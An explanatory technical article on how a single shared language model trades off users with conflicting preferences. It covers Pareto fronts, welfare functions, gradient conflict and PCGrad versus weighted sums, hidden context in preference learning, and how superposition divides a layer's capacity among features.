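# Shared parameters and interference when one model serves users with conflicting preferences

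## One model, many users: the setting and the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A company that offers one to the public usually serves many customers with the same network. A lawyer who wants a citation and a teenager who wants comfort both use it, and what it has learned about serving each of them is stored in the same set of numbers, called parameters. Training that improves the answers for some users can therefore worsen them for others, an effect known as interference. Computer scientists can measure the size of this effect. Whether it also amounts to a judgement about whose interests matter more is partly a question for welfare economics, which compares outcomes by how well off they leave people.

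### How a model learns

The numbers in that store are the model's parameters. Each one sets how strongly one part of the network influences another. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists models ranging from 117 million parameters (GPT-1, 2018) to 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3). A network's capacity is how much it can represent at a given size.

Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss. The loss is a number, chosen by the developers, that measures how far the model's output on the training examples is from the wanted output. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats with fresh examples. Ordinary training reserves no parameters for particular users, so an example from one user can change any of the parameters.

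Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage. The model trains on ordinary text, up to trillions of word-pieces, and the loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the word-piece that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller collection, often tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses.

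For many requests nobody can write down the one good response. Xiao and Zhu use the question of how to live a more environmentally friendly life: an annotator would struggle to compose the ideal reply, but can easily say which of two drafts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score R. For each comparison its loss is

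−log σ(R(preferred draft) − R(rejected draft)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred draft's score pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model: it raises the probability of the preferred draft relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

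RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a model after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A math problem has the same right answer for everyone, but preference training is largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, and reasonable people differ on these.

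### Two users

Suppose user A wants short, blunt answers and user B wants long, gentle ones. L_A is the model's loss on A's examples, which is low when the model answers as A would like, and L_B is the model's loss on B's examples.

The pair is simple but realistic. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained models on opposed tastes of this kind: concise versus very informative answers, and friendly versus unfriendly ones. They used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. They point out that standard RLHF treats the reward as a total of qualities that people generally like, so it cannot represent a quality that one person wants and another dislikes.

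Suppose A and B repeatedly compare a short draft with a long one. A always prefers the short draft and B the long one, and the labels don't record who gave them. If A supplied four of every five labels, the reward model's loss is lowest when σ(short score − long score) = 0.8, so the short draft scores higher. B's labels narrow the gap, but a language model trained only to maximise the score will still give B short drafts, however small the gap. The size of the gap affects the model's behaviour only if the objective includes the penalty for drift or is softened in some other way.

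### The same behaviour for everyone, or behaviour that depends on the user

The problem in that example arises because the model isn't told who is asking. A model that computes its answer from only the request x and its parameters θ has to give A and B the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, to the same request. The alternative is conditional training, in which the input also includes a signal u about the user, and training rewards answers that suit that user. The signal can be a language tag, a user profile or a list of numbers. The answer then depends on x, u and θ.

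Some methods supply the signal only when the model is in use. The simplest is a prompt, a few lines of text placed before the request, which may describe the user or include passages retrieved from the user's history. A shorter prompt can work better than a longer one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, drew profiles from a 57-item questionnaire that scores people on 19 values, such as security or achievement. For each request, their system multiplies each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the question and keeps the top two values. Across 152 profiles, prompts that named only those two values matched users' priorities better than prompts that gave the whole profile or prompts that gave age, gender, politics and ethnicity.

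A preference vector is a more compact signal. It is a list of weights, adding up to one, over qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning* (2021) describes a single network that takes such a vector as input along with the data. For language models, Lee, Cho and Park write the vector in words at the start of the request ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and train the model on a reward with the same weights, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). They then asked the trained model which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed deer, ducks and larger game when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local law when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

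Training a model on the signal makes it respond more strongly. When Lee and colleagues put the same kind of prefix before requests to the base model, which lacked this training, its answers barely changed. The answers of a model they had trained on a different pair of qualities covered a range four to five times as wide. Their base model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023, so the gap is probably smaller for current models that follow instructions well.

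Developers can also use adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that they train while the main model stays fixed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each value, and combining these adapters with the targeted prompts gave their best match to users' priorities. *Panacea* (2024) builds the preference vector itself into an adapter. Adapters can give A and B a few parameters of their own in addition to the many they share, whereas with prompts, profiles and written-out vectors they use exactly the same parameters.

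Sharing one model is appealing largely because it takes less time to train than many separate models. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, training a separate model for each of eleven preference vectors took about 102 hours on a graphics processor, while training one conditional model took about 9.

### The Pareto front

Each setting of the parameters is a point on a chart with L_A on the horizontal axis and L_B on the vertical axis. Lower losses are better, so the best point is the bottom left corner, but a given network usually cannot reach it. The points it can reach form a region whose lower left edge is the Pareto front, the set of points where neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) draws the same picture for a shared speech or language model, with the losses on different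 languages as the axes.

If a model lies above and to the right of the front, another setting of its parameters would serve both users better. A gain for A requires a loss for B only when the model is on the front. Real training can stop short of the front, so a loss for B after an update that helped A is not enough to show that the loss was unavoidable.

Conditional training can remove the trade-off between two users. Let s be the style of an answer, from 0 (short and blunt) to 1 (long and gentle), and suppose that user A's loss is L_A = s² and user B's is L_B = (1 − s)². A model that treats everyone alike has to use the same s for both users. At s = 0.5, each has a loss of 0.25; at s = 0.2, A's loss falls to 0.04 and B's rises to 0.64. Every s from 0 to 1 gives a point on the front. A conditional model can use s = 0 for A and s = 1 for B, which makes both losses zero and shrinks the front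 to a single point.

That result assumes that one set of parameters can hold both behaviours without making either worse. Lee and colleagues' theoretical guarantee depends on a similar assumption, that a single conditional model can come close to the best separately trained model for every preference vector at once. In their experiments, with two or three qualities at a time, the conditional model did match or beat the separate ones. But two or three qualities demand little of 7 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about thousands of users who differ in language, knowledge and taste. Conditional training removes the need for a compromise answer, but the parameters are still shared, and where there are too few of them the front can move away from the corner again.

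### Ways of choosing a point on the front

The front lists the efficient options and is silent on which to take. For that, economists use a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being under an outcome into one score, so that outcomes can be ranked. *Balancing Act* (2024) picks out three forms as arguably the most popular. With u_A and u_B for the well-being of A and B, they are:

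- the weighted sum, w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B, which is utilitarian when the weights are equal;
- the worst-off rule, min(u_A, u_B), also known as egalitarian or Rawlsian;
- the product, u_A × u_B, also known as Nash welfare, for positive levels of well-being.

The factors w_A and w_B are welfare weights, which set how much each person's well-being counts. With equal weights, all three forms are cases of the generalised mean ((u_A^p + u_B^p)/2)^(1/p). This mean is the average when p = 1, approaches the square root of the product as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity.

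The forms can disagree even about options that all lie on the front. Take three candidate models with made-up levels of well-being:

| Model | u_A | u_B | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 28 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The equal-weight sum selects X, the worst-off rule selects Z and the product selects Y. If we measure B's well-being in units a third the size, B's figures triple. The sum then selects Z and the worst-off rule selects Y, although nobody's life has changed. The product still selects Y. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this indifference to scale as a practical reason to prefer the product. Scale matters for language models because a loss is not a measure of well-being. L_B might fall by half while B hardly notices, so treating −L_B as B's well-being is an assumption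 that needs its own defence.

A preference vector, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", describes what one user wants from an answer. It can look like a set of welfare weights, but those determine how much each user counts relative to the others.

### Has training decided how much each user counts?

Developers can choose a welfare function explicitly. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a version of RLHF that estimates a separate reward for each party, then combines the rewards by taking their product, average or minimum, as the designer prefers. Ordinary training has no such step, but Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that it still implies a choice. On their account, a model trained for the highest average accuracy in effect maximises a welfare function in which a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone and all weights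 are equal. They also propose inferring from a system's behaviour which welfare function it would be maximising.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a related result for RLHF on pooled, anonymous labels. They assume that each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features of the answer, and that the questions in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and follows that labeller's choice. Whoever recruits the labellers therefore sets the lottery's odds. These odds are not welfare weights, and using one instead of the other can lead to a different choice of model.

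For A and B, it is easy to work backwards from the model's behaviour to the weight each user receives. Suppose a model that treats everyone alike ends up at s = 0.2. That value minimises w·s² + (1 − w)(1 − s)² when w is 0.8, so the model behaves as if A counted four times as much as B. Nobody need have set this weight explicitly. It may reflect A's data share, the fraction of training examples that came from A, or a training weight, the factor by which A's loss counts in the training objective. In a real network, it may also simply reflect that blunt answers are easier to learn. If A gains when B loses, it is therefore an open question whether the training procedure determined how much each user counts or the 0.8 merely describes where training stopped.

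## How one user's gain becomes another user's loss

At s = 0.2, user A has a loss of 0.04 and user B has a loss of 0.64. B's higher loss could have any of four causes, which look alike to B because in each case training improved the model for A and B got worse answers. What would help B depends on the cause. Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Each task in those experiments stands in for a user, since it has its own examples and its own loss.

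### Four causes and their tests

The network may have too little capacity, so that no setting of its parameters brings both users' losses as low as a network of that size could bring either one alone, even with unlimited data, perfect training and an input that identifies the user. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which k unrelated tasks share one layer of q units in a linear network. All the tasks can reach their best losses at once if q is at least k, but they compete if q is smaller. Adding parameters tests whether capacity is the cause.

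A second possibility is gradient conflict, where the small change to the current parameters that would lower A's loss fastest would raise B's. Conflict does lasting harm only if it causes training to stop short of the Pareto front. In that case, a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) or a longer run should find a model that serves both users better.

A and B may also compete for training data and compute. A training run has a fixed budget, so each example from A takes the place of one from B, and the model may see too few of B's examples to learn what B wants. Developers can test for this by keeping all of A's examples, adding more of B's, and lengthening the run to fit them. Longer training can also reduce gradient conflict, so changing the optimiser while holding the number of steps fixed helps to tell the two problems apart.

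Finally, A and B may want different answers to the same request, and nothing in the input shows which of them is asking. Adding the user's identity to the input tests for this.

In all four tests, the remedy has to lower B's loss without raising A's. Otherwise it has only moved the model along the front.

Suppose users A and B share a large network trained on plenty of data but with no user signal. Adding parameters doesn't help, because a network of any size has to use the same s for both users. A better optimiser doesn't help either, because every s between 0 and 1 is already on the Pareto front. Adding examples from B until they make up half the total moves s from 0.2 to 0.5, which cuts B's loss to 0.25 but raises A's to 0.25. Of these changes, only adding a user signal can lower one user's loss without raising the other's, because the two users no longer have to share s.

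This pair also shows why measuring a conflict between gradients is not enough to identify its cause. With respect to s, A's gradient is 2s and B's is −2(1 − s), so they have opposite signs at every s between 0 and 1. Within that range, any change in s that lowers one loss raises the other, and no optimiser can avoid this.

If B still loses out once the model has the signal, the other tests can separate the remaining causes. In clean cases they come out like this:

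| Situation | Larger network | Different optimiser or longer run | More examples from B | User signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, no user signal | No help | No help | B gains, A loses | Helps |
| User signal, network too small | Helps | No help | B gains, A loses | Already there |
| User signal, large network, training stuck short of the front | No reliable help | Helps | No reliable help | Already there |
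| User signal, large network, few examples from B | No help | Little help | Helps | Already there |

When two causes act together, a single test can miss one of them. Suppose the model has no user signal and is also so small that, even with one, it could shift its style by at most 0.3 either side of 0.5. Without the signal, an even-handed model stays at s = 0.5, and enlarging the network changes nothing, so capacity seems ample. Adding the signal instead lets the model use 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, which cuts each loss from 0.25 to 0.04. Enlarging the network then removes the remaining loss. The tests are therefore worth repeating after any remedy that works.

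In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained image networks of several widths and depths on pairs of tasks or pairs of image types. With photographs and sketches, the shared model did worse than separate models when the network was small and better when it was large. Yet the proportion of conflicting gradients hardly changed with size, so larger networks apparently helped in some way other than by reducing conflict. On one dataset, varying the learning rate (which scales each parameter change) produced about 27 times as much variance in that proportion as varying the network's width did.

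### Negative transfer depends on the baseline

Researchers speak of negative transfer when joint training leaves a task worse off than separate training would have. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, define transfer as the shared model's score on unseen examples of a task, minus the score of a model trained on that task alone. The sign can depend entirely on the resources that the separate model gets. Suppose a shared model answers 78% of B's requests well. With made-up scores for three separate models, the verdicts could be:

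| Separate model for B | Its score | Verdict on the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, with as many examples as the shared model had, all of B's kind | 82% | Negative transfer |
| Half the size, so that two such models cost as much as the shared one | 75% | Positive transfer |
| Same size, trained only on the examples that B supplied | 70% | Positive transfer |

Royer and colleagues compared their shared models with separate, well-tuned models of the same size, one for each task. On a dataset of indoor scenes, several shared models beat the separate model at estimating depth, but none beat it at labelling the objects in each part of the image, so by this standard sharing hurt labelling. However, two separate models have roughly twice as many parameters as one shared model, and Royer and colleagues point out that sharing can still give better accuracy for the number of parameters used.

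The natural baseline for a customer like B is the service B would otherwise have had. Few people could pay for a full-sized private model and dataset, so comparing against the table's top row overstates how much most users lose by sharing. That comparison is still useful for finding out whether A's examples help B less than the same number of B's own would.

A large experiment on fine-tuning data shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) took 110 papers on motor control and used GPT-5-mini to generate eight kinds of exercise, including definitions, critiques of methods and "multi-hop" questions, which require joining several facts. They then fine-tuned models 751 times, each time on a fixed number of examples (6,000 in the main design) split equally among the kinds included, and tested the model on a kind they had left out.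 Training a 32-billion-parameter model on all seven other kinds gave 22% accuracy on multi-hop questions, slightly better than the 20% before fine-tuning but far worse than the 34% it reached with only four of those kinds.

Training on one kind of exercise can also help a second kind while training on the second hurts the first, so one user can gain from sharing a model with another who loses by it. Using definitions in place of an average kind of exercise raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while adding multi-hop questions to the mix lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The two effects clearly had opposite signs in three of the 28 pairs on this model and in four on a model from another family.

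Replacing an average kind of exercise with critiques lowered scores on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points at every size of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The loss persisted in larger models, which is evidence against a shortage of capacity as the cause. Competition for the fixed budget is a more likely cause, though the design can't isolate it. When the total is fixed, a useless kind of exercise does damage by displacing useful ones, and a harmful kind also does damage directly. Adding critiques without removing anything else would separate the two effects.

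### Conflicting gradients and how PCGrad changes them

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way. Take a network with just two parameters, and let the gradients be

g_A = (4, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1).

The cosine of the angle between the gradients g_A and g_B is g_A·g_B / (|g_A||g_B|) = −4/(4√2) ≈ −0.71. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when this cosine is negative.

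Ordinary training on the sum of the losses adds the gradients to get (3, 1) and takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, each loss changes by −η times the dot product of its own gradient with (3, 1), so A's loss falls by 12η and B's rises by 2η. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for a weighted-sum step to raise one of the losses. With two equally weighted losses, B's rises when g_A·g_B is below −|g_B|². This cannot happen when the two gradients have the same length, whatever the angle between them. B's loss rises here because A's gradient points partly against B's and is much longer.

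PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If the cosine is negative, it replaces g_A by

g_A − (g_A·g_B / |g_B|²) g_B,

which is the part of g_A at right angles to g_B, and does the same to g_B using the original g_A. In the example, g_A becomes (2, 2) and g_B becomes (0, 1), so the step follows (2, 3). A's loss falls by 8η and B's by η, so both users gain. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the procedure for every other task in random order.

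The plain sum still lowers the total loss more, by 10η compared with 9η. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict is harmless on its own. They attribute the trouble to a "tragic triad" of conflicting gradient directions, very unequal gradient lengths, and high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. High curvature makes the step help the dominant task less, and harm the other task more, than the gradient implies.

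In the simple case of A and B without a user signal, their gradients with respect to s are exactly opposed, so when PCGrad removes the conflicting part, nothing is left. A model that starts with s anywhere between 0 and 1, such as 0.2, stays there. Yu and colleagues prove that exact opposition can stop the method early, but argue that random sampling of examples makes this unlikely in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks.

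In the original experiments on simulated robot-arm tasks, a single agent trained with PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another, while ordinary shared agents learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate agents eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one. The choice of baseline matters here too, because compared with training separate agents, sharing required much less data but did not improve final success.

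### Special optimisers against a weighted sum

Two studies in 2022 challenged such results and defended the simplest alternative, minimising a weighted sum of the losses with fixed weights.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared a plain, equally weighted sum with PCGrad and several other special optimisers. They tested them on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes and the same robot tasks. No special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum once they had added standard measures against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, or stabilised the robot training. On the faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin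 and colleagues suggest that special optimisers help mainly by limiting overfitting, which other methods can do with less computation.

They also prove that PCGrad amounts to changing the training weights at every step. In the example above, the direction (2, 3) equals 1.25·g_A + 3·g_B, so PCGrad gives B 2.4 times the weight of A for that step. The lengths of the gradients and the angle between them determine this ratio, rather than anyone's decision about how much weight each user should get.

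Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained deliberately small models to translate English into two languages at a time, which should have favoured methods that reduce interference. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs. With French and Chinese, PCGrad and the other specialised optimisers achieved the same best trade-offs as the weighted sums. In most runs, the optimisers' implied weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like weighted sums with fixed weights that had not been deliberately chosen.

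Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, while French had 41 million. A sampling split of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best results on unseen text for both languages at once. The special optimisers settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on unseen text.

Calculating separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep with a similar slowdown, and the deeper model improved the trade-off at every weighting.

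They suspect that poor tuning explains many of the earlier gains. Shifting a coarse grid of learning rates changed their results six to seven times as much as rerunning with new random seeds. Published error rates for PCGrad on the celebrity faces ranged from 8.69% to 10.01%, a wider spread than most of the differences between methods.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether equal weights are good enough. Royer and colleagues' results favour tuning. On six types of image, a small network averaged 42.8% accuracy with PCGrad, 46.8% with equal weights and 48.0% with tuned weights. But tuning raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6% to 60.4% and lowered it on sketches from 46.6% to 45.0%, so a higher average can still leave some users worse off.

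The best argument for special optimisers is geometric. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums can only find the convex parts of a Pareto front. Suppose three models have losses for A and B of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). All three are on the front, but no choice of weights selects the balanced one. If the weights add up to one, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the other models has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less.

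Hu and colleagues prove that this happens in linear networks too small for their tasks, and demonstrate it with three tasks that involve predicting the forces in a robot's arm. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the resulting models clustered where one or two tasks did well, while two versions of another special optimiser, MGDA, found balanced solutions. The network had only one shared unit, an extreme shortage of capacity, and Xin and colleagues saw no such gap in their deeper models. Hu and colleagues note that no theory yet explains why weighted sums do so well in deeper models.

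Later work has mostly weakened the case for blaming gradient conflict. Mueller and colleagues compared joint and separate training in five settings and found that gains and losses on unseen examples appeared within a few passes through the data, even when the models compared had the same training loss. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation but had little or no correlation with accuracy on unseen examples. *AutoScale* (2025) cites large comparisons in which weighted sums do as well as special optimisers or better, and treats the effort of finding good weights as the main open problem.

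The idea has nevertheless returned for language models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad's projection separately inside each module of a model that learns chat and mathematics by reinforcement learning, because conflict varies greatly between modules. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that gradient surgery often takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary training, and selects compatible data in advance instead. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, send examples with conflicting gradients to different blocks of parameters. In text classification, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point over routing trained on the task loss alone. Research continues, with a comparison by Khosrowshahli and colleagues, published in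 November 2026, covering up to 100 objectives at once. For now, a developer whose model serves B badly has more reason to examine the weights, network size and data than to change the optimiser.

### Preferences that depend on something unseen

None of those changes would settle a plain disagreement that the model has no information about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include who gave the feedback, the time of year, and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the safer one.

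The standard reward model treats the effects of hidden context as noise. It assumes that people share one scale of value and sometimes choose inconsistently, more often when two answers are close in value. When 80% of the labels favour the short draft, as in the earlier example, the model treats the other 20% as errors. That would be right if everyone leaned towards short drafts and sometimes wavered, but firm and opposite tastes like those of A and B produce the same data. Collecting more comparisons makes the 80% estimate more precise but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

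Training on users' choices also discards how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college admissions whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority a little but greatly harms poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so a model fitted to users' valuations would favour mentioning it. But 80% of users would choose the answer without the grant, so a model fitted to their choices would favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on such comparisons follows a known voting rule, the Borda count.

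Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without labelling which was which, and the method identified the answers on which the two goals conflicted. This can show that people disagree, but not who wants what. To learn that, the model needs information about the user that includes whatever the preference depends on. In the admissions example, a student's age would probably change little, while family income could change the answer.

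## How a network divides a limited capacity

Even if a model receives the user's identity as input, has plenty of examples from every user, and is trained to the best parameters for its objective, it will serve some users less well if the network is too small to serve everyone at once. Which users these are depends on the objective. Two simplified versions of this problem can be solved exactly, one in which features of the input compete for the dimensions of a layer and one in which whole tasks compete.

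### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer of a network turns its input into a list of D numbers, where D is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the layer can record, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest account, each feature i has its own direction, a vector w_i of D numbers, and the layer adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength x_i. At most D directions can be at right angles to one another. If a layer stores more than D features, which researchers call superposition, some directions overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up traces of others.

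Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss weighted errors on each feature by that feature's importance. After training, some features had a dimension to themselves, some shared dimensions and some were not stored. A network with 20 features and five dimensions stored only the five most important features when every feature was present in every input. As features became rarer, it stored more than five.

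Rare features interfere little with each other because they seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so the sign shows which one is present. Errors occur only when both are present and cancel to zero. This happens with probability p² and causes an error on both features, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. This result depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however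 rare the features are.

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without interfering with each other. Since a request normally comes from one user, features found only in user A's requests may be able to share dimensions with features found only in user B's with little interference.

### Capacity and its marginal value

To measure how much of a layer each feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

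C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has C_i = 1. In the pair stored as +1 and −1, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions. A feature that the layer doesn't store has capacity zero. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities never add up to more than D, so C_i works as the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives.

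Training then has a budget to divide. Let L be the lowest loss the network can reach with a given set of capacities, and assume that extra capacity never raises it, so that the best network uses all D dimensions. Now move a tiny amount ε of capacity from feature j to feature i. The loss changes by

ε (∂L/∂C_i − ∂L/∂C_j).

At the minimum, no transfer of capacity between features can lower the loss. The marginal value of capacity to a feature is −∂L/∂C_i, the amount by which the loss falls per unit of extra capacity. Features that share dimensions have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, so capacity could be transferred in either direction between any two of them, and their marginal values must therefore be equal. A feature that already has a full dimension can have a higher marginal value, because C_i can't exceed 1, and an ignored feature can have a lower one. The argument also requires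 every division of the budget to be achievable by some arrangement of directions, which Scherlis and colleagues prove.

Sharing a dimension between features is worthwhile only if each added unit of capacity is worth less to a feature than the last. If each added unit is worth more, the feature with more capacity gains more from the next unit than the feature with less, and the best division gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing.

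### The closed-form solution

Scherlis and colleagues then solve one network completely. Its inputs x_i are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and it has to produce a single number,

y = Σ v_i x_i²,

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network can calculate D weighted sums of the inputs, square them, and add up the squares and a constant. With fewer squares than features, it can't be exactly right. Write n_i for w_i·w_i, the strength with which the network represents feature i. The expected squared error is

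L = (κ − 1) Σ (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ n_i² (1/C_i − 1).

The first sum is the loss from representing features at the wrong strength. The second is the loss from overlap, which is zero for a feature with its own dimension. The kurtosis κ, the average of x_i⁴, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong.

For a given capacity, the best strength is n_i = (κ − 1) v_i C_i / ((κ − 3) C_i + 2). The marginal value of capacity is 2(n_i/C_i)², which equals

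2 [(κ − 1) v_i / ((κ − 3) C_i + 2)]².

When κ is above 3, this falls as C_i grows, so returns diminish. The equal-marginal-value rule requires n_i/C_i to be the same number, λ, for all the features that share. Solving for the capacity gives

C_i = ((κ − 1) v_i/λ − 2) / (κ − 3),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to D. There are three regimes:

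- if v_i is at least λ, the feature has a full dimension;
- if v_i is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, it shares dimensions;
- if v_i is at most 2λ/(κ − 1), the network ignores it.

When κ is 3 or less, the middle regime disappears and the D most important features get one dimension each.

Take two features, one dimension and a kurtosis of 5. The formula becomes C_i = 2v_i/λ − 1, and the capacities add up to 1 when λ = 2(v_1 + v_2)/3. So

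C_1 = 3 v_1/(v_1 + v_2) − 1.

When the importances of two features are split 60 to 40, the network divides its capacity between them 80 to 20. At 2 to 1, the first feature gets all of it. As long as both features get some capacity, each percentage point of importance that shifts from one to the other shifts three percentage points of capacity. With importances v_1 = 0.6 and v_2 = 0.4, the loss is about 0.59 for the 80–20 network, 0.64 for one that ignores the second feature, and 0.75 for the best network with equal capacities.

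The exaggeration fades as features become rarer. Suppose a feature, when present, is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero. Its kurtosis is then 1.8 divided by the fraction of inputs that contain it, and the capacities are as follows:

| Inputs that contain each feature | Kurtosis | Capacities if importances are 60:40 | Capacities if importances are 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 100:0 | 100:0 |
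| 36% | 5 | 80:20 | 100:0 |
| 10% | 18 | 63:37 | 71:29 |
| 1% | 180 | 60:40 | 67:33 |

When there are many features, a less important one can still get no capacity, even if all of them are rare. For example, if 1,000 features have a kurtosis of 18 and all but one are equally important, the remaining one gets no capacity in a layer of 100 dimensions unless it is more than 57% as important as each of the others. In a layer of 500 dimensions, the threshold falls to 21%.

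Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU and with GeLU, a smoother version of it. They found the same broad pattern of all-or-nothing allocation for common features and sharing for rare ones, but the exact figures differed. In Elhage and colleagues' design, a feature's capacity often stays close to one half over a wide range of importances, because features tend to form opposite pairs.

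### Reading features as users' demands

Scherlis and colleagues write about features, and treating a feature as something a user needs from the model is an interpretation that fits loosely. A feature for French grammar serves every French speaker, and a single request draws on many features. The v_i in the solvable model are also coefficients in one shared output, so users have no separate losses. The importances in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues are closer to training weights because they multiply the loss on each feature.

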